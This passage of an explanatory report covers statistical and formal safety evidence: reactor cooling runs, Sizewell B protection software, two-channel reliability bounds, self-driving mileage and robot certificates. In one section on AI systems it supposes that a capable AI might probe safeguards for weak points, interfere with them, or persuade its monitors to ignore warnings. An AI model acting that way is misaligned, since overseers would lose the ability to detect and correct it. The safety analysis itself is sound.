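| The cladding exceeds 2,200 °F | 0.05 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| The core then suffers severe damage | 0.2 (assumed) | 10^-7 |
| The containment building then fails to hold the radioactivity | 0.1 (assumed) | 10^-8 |

For comparison, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) reports that owners using risk figures to justify certain plant changes would have to keep the total frequency of core damage below 10^-4 per reactor-year and that of large early releases of radioactivity below 10^-5. The chain is a thousand times below both limits.

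The 59 runs contribute little to that result. If the cladding exceeded the limit after every large break, the frequency of a release would rise only from 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-7, still 50 times below the threshold. The error rate matters even less. If all 59 runs stay within the limit, they also give 99.9% confidence that at most 11% of possible runs exceed it, so an unlucky set of runs would probably raise the final figure by a factor of no more than about two.

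The chain leaves out some important ways to fail. The 5% figure depends on the emergency system working roughly as the analysis expects, but the pumps may not start. An earthquake could break the pipe and crack the containment together, in which case multiplying the probabilities would give far too low a figure. Small breaks are also more common than large ones, and for small breaks, according to the guide, calculation errors matter much less than whether the equipment is available and whether operators recognise the accident.

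Crossing the temperature limit does not immediately destroy the core either. The limit is meant to stop the cladding from becoming brittle and reacting too fast with steam, and the cladding melts at around 1,850 °C, about 650 °C higher. But that margin has been controversial. Researchers had found further ways for cladding to become brittle by the time the NRC published its proposed rule, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014). Petitioners also challenged the 2,200 °F limit itself, and the NRC (2021) rejected their petitions.

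The 2026 proposal would rely more heavily on the rarity of the accident, letting owners treat the largest breaks as beyond the events a plant must be designed for and analyse them with less conservative methods. The NRC does not regard rarity as sufficient, though. For most newly permitted plant changes, the total increase in core damage frequency would have to stay below 10^-6 per reactor-year, and the increase in large early release frequency below 10^-7. Owners would also have to maintain defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commission expects to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

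### Reruns and random seeds

A plant for which 1% of possible runs exceed the limit is well within the criterion, but it has a 45% chance of at least one bad run among 59. Its owner will then want to try again, and restarting raises the error rate, as it does for any zero-failure test. If exactly 5% of possible runs exceed the limit, a plant has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten sets of 59 runs.

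Extending the campaign looks more respectable, but it also raises the error rate. Suppose an analyst who sees one bad run among 59 continues to 93 runs and uses the second-highest value, then, if necessary, continues to 124 and uses the third-highest. Each rule alone has an error rate of at most 5%, but the whole procedure would pass a plant at the boundary 9.3% of the time. Committing to 124 runs at the start keeps the 5% rate and still gives a good plant an 87% chance of passing.

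In the illustrative plant, two campaigns that differ only in their random seeds would typically give peak temperatures about 70 °F apart. Chance alone can therefore move the reported figure by more than 50 °F, the threshold above which the regulation treats a difference caused by a change or error in the model as significant.

The 1989 guide's advice on statistics doesn't cover reruns or seeds, understandably, since it was written for analysts who would fit a distribution. It does call for them to describe and justify their method, so NRC reviewers have grounds to ask how many sets of runs came before the one submitted. A stronger safeguard would be to fix the number of runs in advance and take the seed from a public beacon, as with ARIA's randomised traces.

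### Judgment and code error

A computer can draw inputs at random only after someone decides how likely each value is. Engineers know some of these distributions from measurements but have to estimate others using their judgment. If the illustrative plant's temperatures really varied two and a half times as much as the analyst assumed, about 9% of accidents would exceed the limit instead of 0.04%. A campaign of 59 runs drawn from the analyst's distribution would still pass 97% of the time.

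The guide requires the analyst to justify the distribution and range of each parameter, and to take more care as the result approaches 2,200 °F. It also accepts a cautious fixed value in place of a distribution. The analyst treats the size and location of the break similarly, finding the worst break and estimating the uncertainty for that one, provided this uncertainty also covers the others. The regulator uses a worst case where probabilities would be hard to defend, as with satellite faults in automatic landing.

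Errors in the computer code are more serious because more runs do not reveal them. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* examines how an imperfect code affects Wilks-type analyses and concludes that these analyses remain a robust way to provide assurance. That is plausible if the errors vary from run to run and the analyst includes this variation in the sampling. But if the code calculated every temperature 300 °F too low, the runs would not reveal a 9% chance of exceeding the limit.

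The NRC relies on experiments to check the codes. The regulation requires comparisons with applicable data, and the guide calls for tests of individual processes and of whole cooling systems at several scales. However, most test facilities are much smaller than a power reactor, and most whole-system experiments use electrically heated rods, which cannot show how nuclear fuel behaves. The guide therefore requires analysts to assess the effects of scale and to add separate uncertainties for the fuel. Under the guide, a code is unacceptable if it cannot handle the change of scale and its predictions err on the dangerous side. A later guide, RG 1.203, covers the development and assessment of accident codes more generally.

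The checking continues after approval. An owner who finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Smaller errors count together toward that threshold, even if some raise the temperature and others lower it. The NRC can restrict a reactor's operation if its analysis no longer satisfies the rule. The 2026 proposal keeps that power and gives examples of when the NRC might use it, such as when a model is applied outside the range of its data or when somebody discovers a phenomenon unknown at the time of approval.

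Regulatory guidance can also become outdated. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2013) found that RG 1.157 lacked newer data. The 2026 proposal would also let owners change some calculation methods without prior review if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The Advisory Committee supports the overhaul but warns that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety weaknesses.

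### When 59 runs would be enough for an AI system

The closest equivalent would be an AI system that acts only in rare emergencies, such as one that takes over switching on a power grid after a fault that happens once in 100,000 years. Conventional circuit breakers would protect the equipment if the AI let the voltage drift too far. If engineers have tested the grid model against real faults, 59 simulations without a failure could reasonably support using the AI, because most of the safety comes from the rarity of the fault and from the breakers.

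Rarity does not reduce the risk from an AI agent that works every day. To match the 5 × 10^-7 a year in the reactor chain, an agent that performs one task a day would need a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10^-9 per task. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 2.2 billion runs without a failure, or 69 years of processor time at one second a run. Reliable safeguards behind the agent would reduce the number of runs needed, but only if the agent could not interfere with them. Engineers can study how a melting core might damage the containment, but the core does not look for the weakest point, as a capable AI system might. Such a system might also persuade the people who monitor it to ignore a warning.

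The frequency of the emergency also has to be outside anyone's control. If an attacker could cause the grid fault at will, the factor of 10^-5 would no longer apply, and the attacker could choose the conditions under which the AI system performs worst. The 59 runs would then be weak evidence about the risk, even if the breakers were perfect.

The reactor calculation also benefits from decades of experiments on how water, steam and fuel behave. The Advisory Committee doubts that rules based on experience with large water-cooled reactors automatically provide enough layers of protection for new designs with little operating history. It suggests assessing those layers separately. Developers of a new AI system usually have even less operating history, and they seldom have a smaller version whose failures reliably predict those of the larger one.

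## Reactor protection software: combining tests with proofs

The cooling analysis assumes that the reactor shuts down and the emergency pumps start. At Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk that began generating in the mid-1990s, a computer triggers both. Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary safety system, according to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992). Its owner, Nuclear Electric, therefore had to persuade the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, that the software would work in an accident.

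The primary protection system has four parallel channels, called guardlines. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists the signals they monitor, such as the neutron flux and the power density in the fuel. If two of the four detect a signal beyond its limit, the system drops the control rods and operates the pumps and valves needed for that fault. Having four copies guards against a broken component but not against a programming error, because every copy makes the same mistake at the same moment.

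A minister told Parliament that a second system without computers would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The reactor would depend on the software alone for rarer faults.

### The dispute over 100,000 lines

In 1992 the government's nuclear safety advisers warned that some design faults would remain undetected because the software was so complex, and that the back-up did not cover every fault. The inspectorate asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the back-up as a "prudent" measure. The company denied that the existing back-up was inadequate.

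The following January, the British Computer Society also raised concerns in an open letter, saying it was "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines (Wilkie, 1993, *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*). It saw gaps in the evidence that the program met its specification, and suggested upgrading the back-up. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager answered that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. By March, the inspectorate had replied that it was already dealing with the points raised, and the company saw no need for changes (Hansard, 1993).

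Both sides were partly right. Nobody could show that 100,000 lines of code were free of faults, but the company needed only a low probability of failure per demand (an occasion when the plant needs the system to act).

### Reading the code and running it

*Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes the inspectorate's "special case procedure" for software-based protection. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. According to Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, reviewers had to check the documents and the code, trace each requirement to its implementation, and show that the compiled program matched the source. The work took 250 person-years, or one person-year for every 400 lines.

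Analysts also examined the code without running it, a method called static analysis. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers this work, which began only after the software was written. One technique, symbolic execution, replaces each variable with the expression that produced it until the output is a single formula in terms of the inputs. The analyst then compares that formula with the specification.

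Suppose a program should trip the reactor when the average of four readings exceeds 15,000, on a scale from 0 to 20,000. It adds the readings in 16-bit arithmetic, which returns to zero at 65,536, and divides by four. If the average is 16,500, the sum is 66,000, which the program stores as 464. It then calculates an average of 116 and does not trip the reactor. Inspecting the formula reveals the error. Testing with slowly rising readings does not, because the program trips the reactor before the sum reaches 65,536. Only a very fast accident exposes the fault. If one demand in 100,000 is that fast, a test of 30,000 random demands has a 74% chance of missing the fault.

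Static analysis can also miss faults. MALPAS, the tool used at Sizewell B, works on its own restricted notation, so analysts first had to translate the program, and a translation error can hide an error in the code. The analysis also does not cover faulty wiring or a sensor that responds late.

The inspectorate therefore wanted dynamic tests too. In these tests, a rig feeds the protection system signals that simulate randomly varied accidents and checks that it acts in time. Canadian engineers had done this for the Darlington nuclear plant, and Welbourne reports about 10,000 successful trips. By the zero-failure rule, that record supports an upper limit of 3 × 10^-4 on the probability of failure per demand, at 95% confidence. The failure probability claimed for each of Darlington's two protection systems was about 10^-4, for which 10,000 demands without a failure give only 63% confidence.

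After Sizewell B opened, the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations returned to the subject in *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997). It judged recent British experience very expensive "given the rather modest integrity that was accepted". It gave the "present claim limit" for software as 10^-4 failures per demand and advised against safety cases that need higher reliability than anyone can demonstrate.

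### Thirty thousand demands

Testing can show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 10^-4. This takes 29,956 demands without a failure, which one test rig can run in about 104 days if each simulated accident lasts five minutes.

Flight-control software would need three billion hours of testing to support its failure limit, far more than reactor protection software needs, for two reasons. The protection system has to act only when something goes wrong, so testers can skip the time between demands. At ten demands a year, 30,000 test demands represent 3,000 years of operation. The reactor target is also looser. At the same demand rate, a system that fails on one demand in 10,000 fails about once in 1,000 years, or 10^-7 per hour, which is a hundred times the aircraft limit.

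An annex to the International Electrotechnical Commission's industrial safety standard, IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000), lists the failure-free record needed for each safety integrity level, a grade of reliability from 1 to 4.

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
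| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

These figures assume no failures and use the strict end of each range. Showing only that a system reaches level 3 or better, with p below 10^-3, would take 3,000 demands. For systems that work continuously, level 4 takes three billion hours.

The annex requires the tests to have the same distribution as real demands, the runs to be independent, and the tester to be able to detect every failure. It also accepts operating experience from several sites, provided they run the identical version in similar use and report their failures reliably.

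Independence is easily lost when a tester skips the months of normal operation between demands. Suppose a program counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number and stops responding when the number overflows, after about 50 days. A rig that restarts the program before each five-minute test will never trigger this failure, however many demands it simulates, but in the plant every demand after the overflow will fail.

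Another calculation in the annex shows how analysis can strengthen random tests. Suppose a program has 4,000 distinct properties, and each run tests one of them with equal probability. The chance that 75,000 runs miss at least one property is at most

4,000 × (1 − 1/4,000)^75,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-5.

If every run succeeds, the tester has almost certainly checked everything, which is a much stronger result than a limit of 4 × 10^-5 on p. But somebody has to establish the number 4,000 by analysing the program, and show that a property that works once will always work.

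### What regulators ask for now

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over the inspectorate's work, still asks for two kinds of evidence. One is production excellence, meaning good practice from specification to finished system, including tests of every function. The other is independent confidence-building measures, an outside assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose. An earlier edition of ONR's guidance sets a default failure probability of about 0.1 per demand for complex technology until the operator justifies a lower figure, and treats 10^-4 as the lowest figure anyone can justify for a computer.

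The current edition, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), made no technical changes to the previous one and is due for review in December 2026. ONR is also revising its broader principles, and its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is out for consultation.

Sampled bounds are confidence-building measures. EDF's *I&C tools, development process and substantiation*, part of the safety report for its UK reactor design, lists statistical testing as one such measure. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020), Hinkley Point C's protection software must also pass a check with the code analysis tool MALPAS before operators load any fuel, and the contractor expected this to be the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool.

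A report from STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, quotes an older Finnish rule that the probability of failing to shut the reactor down must be below 10^-5 per demand "with a good confidence". If "good" means 95%, meeting the rule by testing alone would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

In the United States, the NRC paid for a study of how to produce such figures. The aim was a failure probability per demand that analysts could enter in a plant's risk assessment, next to the figures for pumps and valves. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, worked with the control system of an experimental cooling loop at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper on the same project, explains that a failure needs both a defect and a condition that triggers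 it. Counting defects is therefore not enough, and the tester has to reproduce the software's operating conditions, including how its inputs change over time and the system's prior state.

The approach differs sharply from DO-178C, which leaves software out of the calculation. Nuclear regulators need a number for software because they add up the risk from the whole plant, and any figure they assume for the software affects the total. Analysts still account for software in different ways. A research project for ONR reviewed 52 documents from nuclear power and other industries and held workshops to suggest better guidance on how plant risk assessments should treat software.

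### One tested channel and one that may be perfect

A limit of 10^-4 is not enough for the most frequent faults. Welbourne notes that events such as loss of feedwater, the supply to the steam generators, can happen up to ten times a year. Many regulators want releases of radioactivity to occur less than once in a million years, so protection against these faults must fail on fewer than one demand in 10^7. Showing this by testing would take 30 million demands without a failure, or 285 years on one rig.

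Plants therefore use two systems. French operators claimed a failure probability of about 10^-4 for their main computer system and 10^-2 for a separate one, and multiplied the two. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they assume that two software systems fail independently. A difficult demand can make both fail, and the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together far more often than independence would predict.

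Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product of probabilities that avoids this assumption. One channel is complicated, and testing supports an estimate of its failure probability. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning it never fails on any demand.

Let a be the tested channel's failure probability per demand, and b the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. Either channel can make the plant safe. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the tested channel does. The system's failure probability is then at most

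b × (chance that the tested channel fails, given that the simple channel is imperfect).

The tested channel fails on a fraction a of demands whether or not its partner is perfect, so the bound is a × b.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, stress that the system's pfd is not the product of the two channels' failure probabilities. Perfection is a property of the channel and doesn't vary from one demand to the next.

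With a = 10^-4 and b = 0.01, the bound is 10^-6. Two tested channels that each fail with probability 10^-4 could have a joint failure probability anywhere from 0 to 10^-4. Reaching 10^-7 with the same a requires b = 0.001, or a 99.9% chance of perfection, which is a strong claim for anything more complicated than a few relays.

Several conditions apply:

- The simple channel must cover the demand. At Sizewell B the back-up covered only the likelier faults, which is where it matters most. With a = 10^-4, ten faults a year and b = 0.001 give at most one unprotected fault in a million years. A fault that happens once in 1,000 years gives one in ten million years with no back-up at all.
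- Perfection must mean doing what the plant needs. A channel that meets a mistaken specification is imperfect, and b has to include that possibility.
- Hardware can break, so a perfect design may still fail. The chance of a breakdown has to be added to b, and the breakdowns must be independent of the tested channel's failures.
- The demands must not come from an adversary. An attacker who knows where the tested channel fails can choose that demand every time, which raises a to 1 and leaves only b.

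The derivation also treats a and b as known numbers. An assessor is unsure of both, and a single misunderstanding could raise both. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers have misunderstood the plant. If they have, a is 0.01 and b is 0.5. If not, a is 10^-4 and b is 0.01. The averages of a and b are about 2 × 10^-4 and 0.015, and their product is about 3 × 10^-6. But the average of a × b is about 5 × 10^-5, roughly 17 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% case. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, therefore restate the earlier result as a claim about chance in the system, which leaves the assessor's doubts to be handled separately.

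Zhao and colleagues also consider a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that may fail, but extremely rarely. If b is the chance that something is wrong with the channel, and its failure probability is otherwise at most 10^-8, the bound becomes a × b + 10^-8. Quasi-perfection is easier to defend than perfection and adds only 10^-8 to the bound.

### How a proof shortens the test

A proof can also reduce how much testing a single system needs. Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-prior method from the discussion of colliders, can be used to calculate the reduction.

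Let c be the initial confidence that p is 0. To show that p is probably no more than 10^-4, the worst assumption puts the remaining probability, 1 − c, just above 10^-4, where failures are hardest to detect. The odds that the software exceeds the limit start at (1 − c) to c. Each clean demand multiplies them by 0.9999. They have to fall to 5 to 95, so the number of clean demands n must satisfy

((1 − c)/c) × 0.9999^n ≤ 5/95.

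With c = 0.9, this takes about 7,500 demands without a failure, a quarter of the usual 30,000. If the assessor cares instead about the chance that the system fails on the next demand, the worst-case assumption puts the remaining probability on a failure rate near 1/n, and the number of tests falls much further.

| Confidence before testing that p is 0 | Clean demands for a 95% probability that p is at most 10^-4 | Clean demands for at most a 10^-4 chance that the next one fails |
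|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 | 11,000 |
| 50% | 29,400 | 2,800 |
| 90% | 7,500 | 390 |
| 99% | none | 37 |

The main objection is that the assessor has to justify c. At 99%, the tests barely matter and the claim rests almost entirely on the assessor's faith in the proof. A developer's record could justify that figure, but under the rule that gives a 1 in 12 chance of a flaw after ten flawless projects, reaching 99% takes 98 projects, each confirmed as perfect. The 16 bugs found in three verified distributed systems are evidence against so high a figure, at least for software of that size. A claim of 50% or 90% is easier to believe for a small, fully analysed program, and 90% still saves most of the testing.

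The benefit also disappears at the first failure, which proves that p is above 0 and so reduces c to zero. The assessor then has to start again, after a correction that may have introduced a new fault.

The proof and the tests must not share a mistake either. If the specification sets the trip limit 50 degrees too high, the proof and the test rig will both check the program against the wrong limit and pass it. If there is a 1% chance of such an error, no number of successful test demands can raise the assessor's confidence above 99%, because a system with the error passes the tests as easily as one without it.

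## Self-driving cars and robots: safety claims from miles driven and simulated

Testers of reactor software can skip the quiet months between demands, but developers of self-driving cars have to drive every mile on real roads because danger can arise in any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues use mileage as their simplest example of a quantitative safety assessment. They write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate in the same operating conditions is "probably" below one in a million miles.

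A million miles without a failure gives 63% confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles. A thousand clean runs give the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand runs. By the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence in the one-per-million limit takes about three million miles without a failure.

Interventions are also an imperfect measure of failure. A nervous test driver takes over when the car would have coped, which makes the car look less safe than it is. A driver who trusts the car too much doesn't intervene in near misses, so they count as successes.

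### Matching human drivers

In *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. This calculation uses the zero-failure rule again. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

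A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Fleets that are safer than human drivers can also fail the test. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

Claims about more frequent types of crash need far fewer miles. Suppose a driverless fleet has driven 100 million miles and its operator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet has fewer crashes of some type than human drivers would have on the same roads.

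| How often human drivers have such a crash | Expected in 100 million miles at the human rate | Most the fleet can have and still support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | 100 | 83 |
| Once per 10 million miles | 10 | 4 |
| Once per 92 million miles (about the rate of deaths) | 1.1 | None is still too many |

With 100 million miles, an operator can therefore support quite precise claims about minor crashes and rougher ones about serious injuries, but none about deaths. A fleet with no deaths over that distance could still have a true rate of three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer minor crashes requires assuming that the car's rare failures resemble its common ones. That assumption would be wrong for a car that avoids almost every minor collision in slow traffic but can fail to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road.

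The comparison is only as reliable as the human crash rate it uses. If the human average covers driving on rural roads and in old cars, a fleet that drives modern cars around a few cities will look safer than it is. If people leave many small collisions unreported and the operator reports every scrape, the fleet will look less safe than it is. These errors don't shrink as the miles accumulate, and the interval around the fleet's crash rate doesn't account for them.

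### When other drivers adapt

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the safety assessment in their million-mile example might no longer hold if human drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and drive more aggressively around them. The tested system would itself cause this distribution shift.

Suppose a fleet drives three million miles without a crash while other drivers cut in front of its cars once every 100 miles. The record supports an upper limit of one crash per million miles and, because it includes 30,000 cut-ins, an upper limit of one crash per 10,000 cut-ins. If people learn that these cars always give way and start cutting in every 10 miles, the limit per cut-in allows one crash per 100,000 miles, so the limit per mile is now ten times too optimistic even though the cars have not changed.

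Reporting the limit per cut-in would let anyone recalculate the risk when traffic changes. It would not help if drivers also started cutting in closer, because the 30,000 recorded cut-ins contain little evidence about manoeuvres that drivers had not yet tried.

### Provable probabilistic safety

Simulation is the obvious way to cover more situations. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for turning simulated driving into what they would call a proof. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine, such as a car or a household robot.

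They reject two other approaches. The first is a deterministic proof that the car is safe in every possible scenario. Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the AI model, and a mathematical description broad enough to cover every odd case also covers many situations that never happen, so the verifier rejects safe behaviour. They know of no self-driving car that anyone has proved crash-free in real traffic. The second is ordinary simulation, which is feasible, but the simulator may differ from reality and understate the risk. They propose to prove that the risk is below a chosen threshold, θ, and then to keep lowering the threshold.

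The plan starts by setting aside a region of scenarios in which formal methods can prove that the system never fails. Testers then sample simulated scenarios outside that region. By their Theorem 1, the real risk from those scenarios is below θ if

observed failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ.

The sampling error is the difference between the failure rate observed in the simulated runs and the simulator's true failure rate. The system error is the change in risk when the real car, with its sensors and brakes, replaces the simulated one. The environment error is the change in risk when real roads, weather and traffic replace simulated ones. Untested scenarios have no separate term. Those inside the proven region contribute nothing, and the sampling error has to account for the rest.

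The theorem is true because the real risk equals the observed rate plus three errors, and replacing each error with its absolute value cannot lower the total. But it gives no reason to think that any of the three errors is small.

Suppose the threshold is one crash per million trips and the simulator contains no fallen ladders. If real cars meet a fallen ladder once in 200,000 trips, and this car crashes into half of them, the environment error is at least 2.5 × 10^-6, or two and a half times the threshold. A billion crash-free simulated trips would not reduce that error.

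Finding the ladders missing from the simulator takes data from real roads, though not necessarily from self-driving cars. Cameras on a million ordinary trips would record about five ladders, without anyone's life depending on the AI system. If three million recorded trips contained nothing that the simulator lacks, that would support an upper bound of 10^-6, at 95% confidence, on the share of trips that do. The simulator would still need the right frequencies for everything it includes.

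This works only for surroundings that do not react to the car. He and colleagues separate "naturalistic" variables, such as the weather, from "adversarial" ones, which the system's own behaviour affects and which testers should set to the worst reasonable case. They treat the behaviour of surrounding vehicles as naturalistic and fit a model of it to ordinary driving data. But drivers who learn to exploit a cautious car belong in the adversarial group, and moving them there would bring back some of the pessimism the plan is supposed to avoid.

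#### Proving more, sampling less

Their Theorem 2 concerns how much the proven region reduces the testing needed. Suppose the region covers 99% of scenarios. Then 30,000 runs outside it without a failure support a limit of 10^-4 on the failure probability there, which is 10^-6 overall. Plain sampling would need three million runs to support the same overall limit. But the tester has to know that the remaining scenarios make up only 1% of real driving, and that share comes from the same estimated distribution. The proven region also does not reduce the system and environment errors. The proof treats the smaller sampling error as certain, but a larger sample only makes a smaller error likely.

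He and colleagues suggest the central limit theorem as the straightforward way to handle sampling error. For a safe car, this method has the same fault as the Wald interval. They acknowledge that estimating very low risks would need impractically many runs, and suggest methods that concentrate on rare failures, such as importance sampling and subset simulation.

#### Keeping the bound during use

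In deployment, new data would update the model of the environment whenever traffic or roads change. He and his colleagues expect these updates to be rare because most conditions are stable for long periods. Every change to the car's software would require a new verification, since one update can alter its behaviour drastically, and faster sampling methods would have to keep up with the updates. They know of no one who has put an effective solution for updates into practice.

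Repeated verification also raises the error rate, as restarting a test campaign does. Keeping the overall rate at 5% over a year of weekly releases takes 2.3 times as many runs for each version. That is feasible in simulation but not on the road, where each version already takes 275 million miles.

#### Whether "provable" is earned

He and colleagues describe their approach as being as reliable as a deterministic proof. That is true only if the system error and the environment error are known, and both depend on the real distribution of scenarios, which nobody has. They suggest, among other methods, density ratio estimation, which uses samples to estimate how much more likely each scenario is in reality than in the simulator. If the method has a confidence limit, the final result is a sampled confidence bound, and its error rate includes those of all the estimates that went into it. Without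 a confidence limit, the left-hand side of the inequality is a guess.

The paper presents the plan as a roadmap and acknowledges how hard these errors are to calculate. The provable part is an inequality that holds for any car and any simulator, so the claim that a particular car's risk is below θ would still rest on measurements.

They also claim an advantage over statistical model checking, which they say needs an explicit model with a probability for every transition. But a statistical checker only has to run the model, so it can use a learned simulator too. An explicit model does have an advantage they don't mention, because a critic can read it and notice if it leaves something out, such as ladders.

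### A robot certificate with two numbers

A guarantee that covers only how the robot responds to its sensors doesn't need a learned simulator. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's control system into two parts. A large pretrained model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small neural network then chooses the action from that list and readings from simple safety sensors, which in the indoor task are 11 laser distance measurements.

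Verification tools can handle the small network, which has two layers of 32 units. The safety rules have to hold for every possible list from the large model, so it doesn't matter if that model misreads the scene or invents an object. A program called ε-ProVe divides the small network's inputs into regions and certifies the regions where the network obeys the rules. In the other regions, a runtime shield replaces unsafe actions.

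Under the certificate, at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe, with 99.99% confidence. The 0.5% is a share of the volume of possible inputs, and a robot does not visit all inputs equally often.

Corsi and colleagues bound the share of time in which the robot violates a rule. It is at most the product of 0.5%, the certified share of the inputs, and the highest density with which the robot visits any input. That density is 1 if the robot spreads its time evenly over the whole input space. But if each of the 11 laser readings always stays within the same half of its range, the robot visits at most 1/2,048 of the input space. The highest density is then at least 2,048, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it does not limit violations at all. The random endings in the DNA synthesiser example had the same weakness.

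Much of the practical evidence therefore comes from the shield and the simulations. The table gives results from 100 test episodes per policy, averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Violations without and with the shield | Success without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% and 0% | 73.1% and 71.3% |
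| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% and 0% | 80.1% and 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% and 0% | 89.6% and 87.2% |

A hundred episodes without a violation support an upper limit of about 3% on the violation rate per episode, at 95% confidence. Corsi and colleagues also ran a physical robot for 18 episodes. The robot had no collisions when it used the shield and a collision rate of 27.8% when it didn't, which is good evidence that the shield works. But 18 episodes without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 15% at the same confidence level.

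For the physical robot, they used 100 sample points instead of 3,500 and claimed 97.6% confidence at the same 0.5% target. By the zero-failure rule, 100 points with no failures would give only 39% confidence, so the 97.6% figure either relies on some further step in the procedure or is too high.

Like the ACAS Xu rules, the guarantee covers how a small network responds to its inputs, not what happens in the world afterwards. If a badly calibrated laser gives the network a false distance, the network may still respond correctly to that input. If the 11 beams are evenly spaced over the 180 degrees they cover, neighbouring beams are 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, enough for a chair leg to fit between them. Corsi and colleagues also exclude hazards that the robot can recognise only by understanding the scene, such as a glass too near the edge of a table.

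### Proving that the car did not cause the crash

The best-known attempt to prove that self-driving cars are safe in traffic comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted a standard that every self-driving car must meet, and a way to verify it that would not become too expensive for millions of cars. They proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of careful driving that people can inspect.

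Its rule for following another car shows how such a proof works. Let v be the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes r seconds to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, and the car in front never brakes harder than B. The safe gap is

v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if that is negative. The first three terms are the furthest the car behind can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the car in front can stop. A car that starts with at least this gap, and responds within r seconds whenever the gap becomes too small, cannot run into the car in front, whatever that car does within the limits.

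When both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), with r = 1 second and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 103 metres. The proof requires no miles driven, and it covers braking patterns that would never turn up in a test.

The guarantee depends on b, the braking rate the rule assumes for the car behind. On a wet road that car may manage only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4. If the car in front then brakes as hard as it can, the car behind hits it at 16 metres per second, about 36 miles per hour, even if it kept the required gap. Engineers could choose a lower b, but the gap would grow to 145 metres, and on a busy motorway other drivers would fill it.

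The car must also see the vehicle in front and judge its distance and speed. The proof takes those measurements as given, so evidence for them must come from road or simulator tests, with the usual error rate. A proof about following distances could supply part of the proven region in He and colleagues' plan, which would let testers concentrate on perception.

A car sometimes has to break the ordinary rules of the road. In an example from Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car must swerve into the next lane, even across lane markings, if it can do so without causing another collision. That depends on what its sensors detect in that lane and what the drivers there do next.

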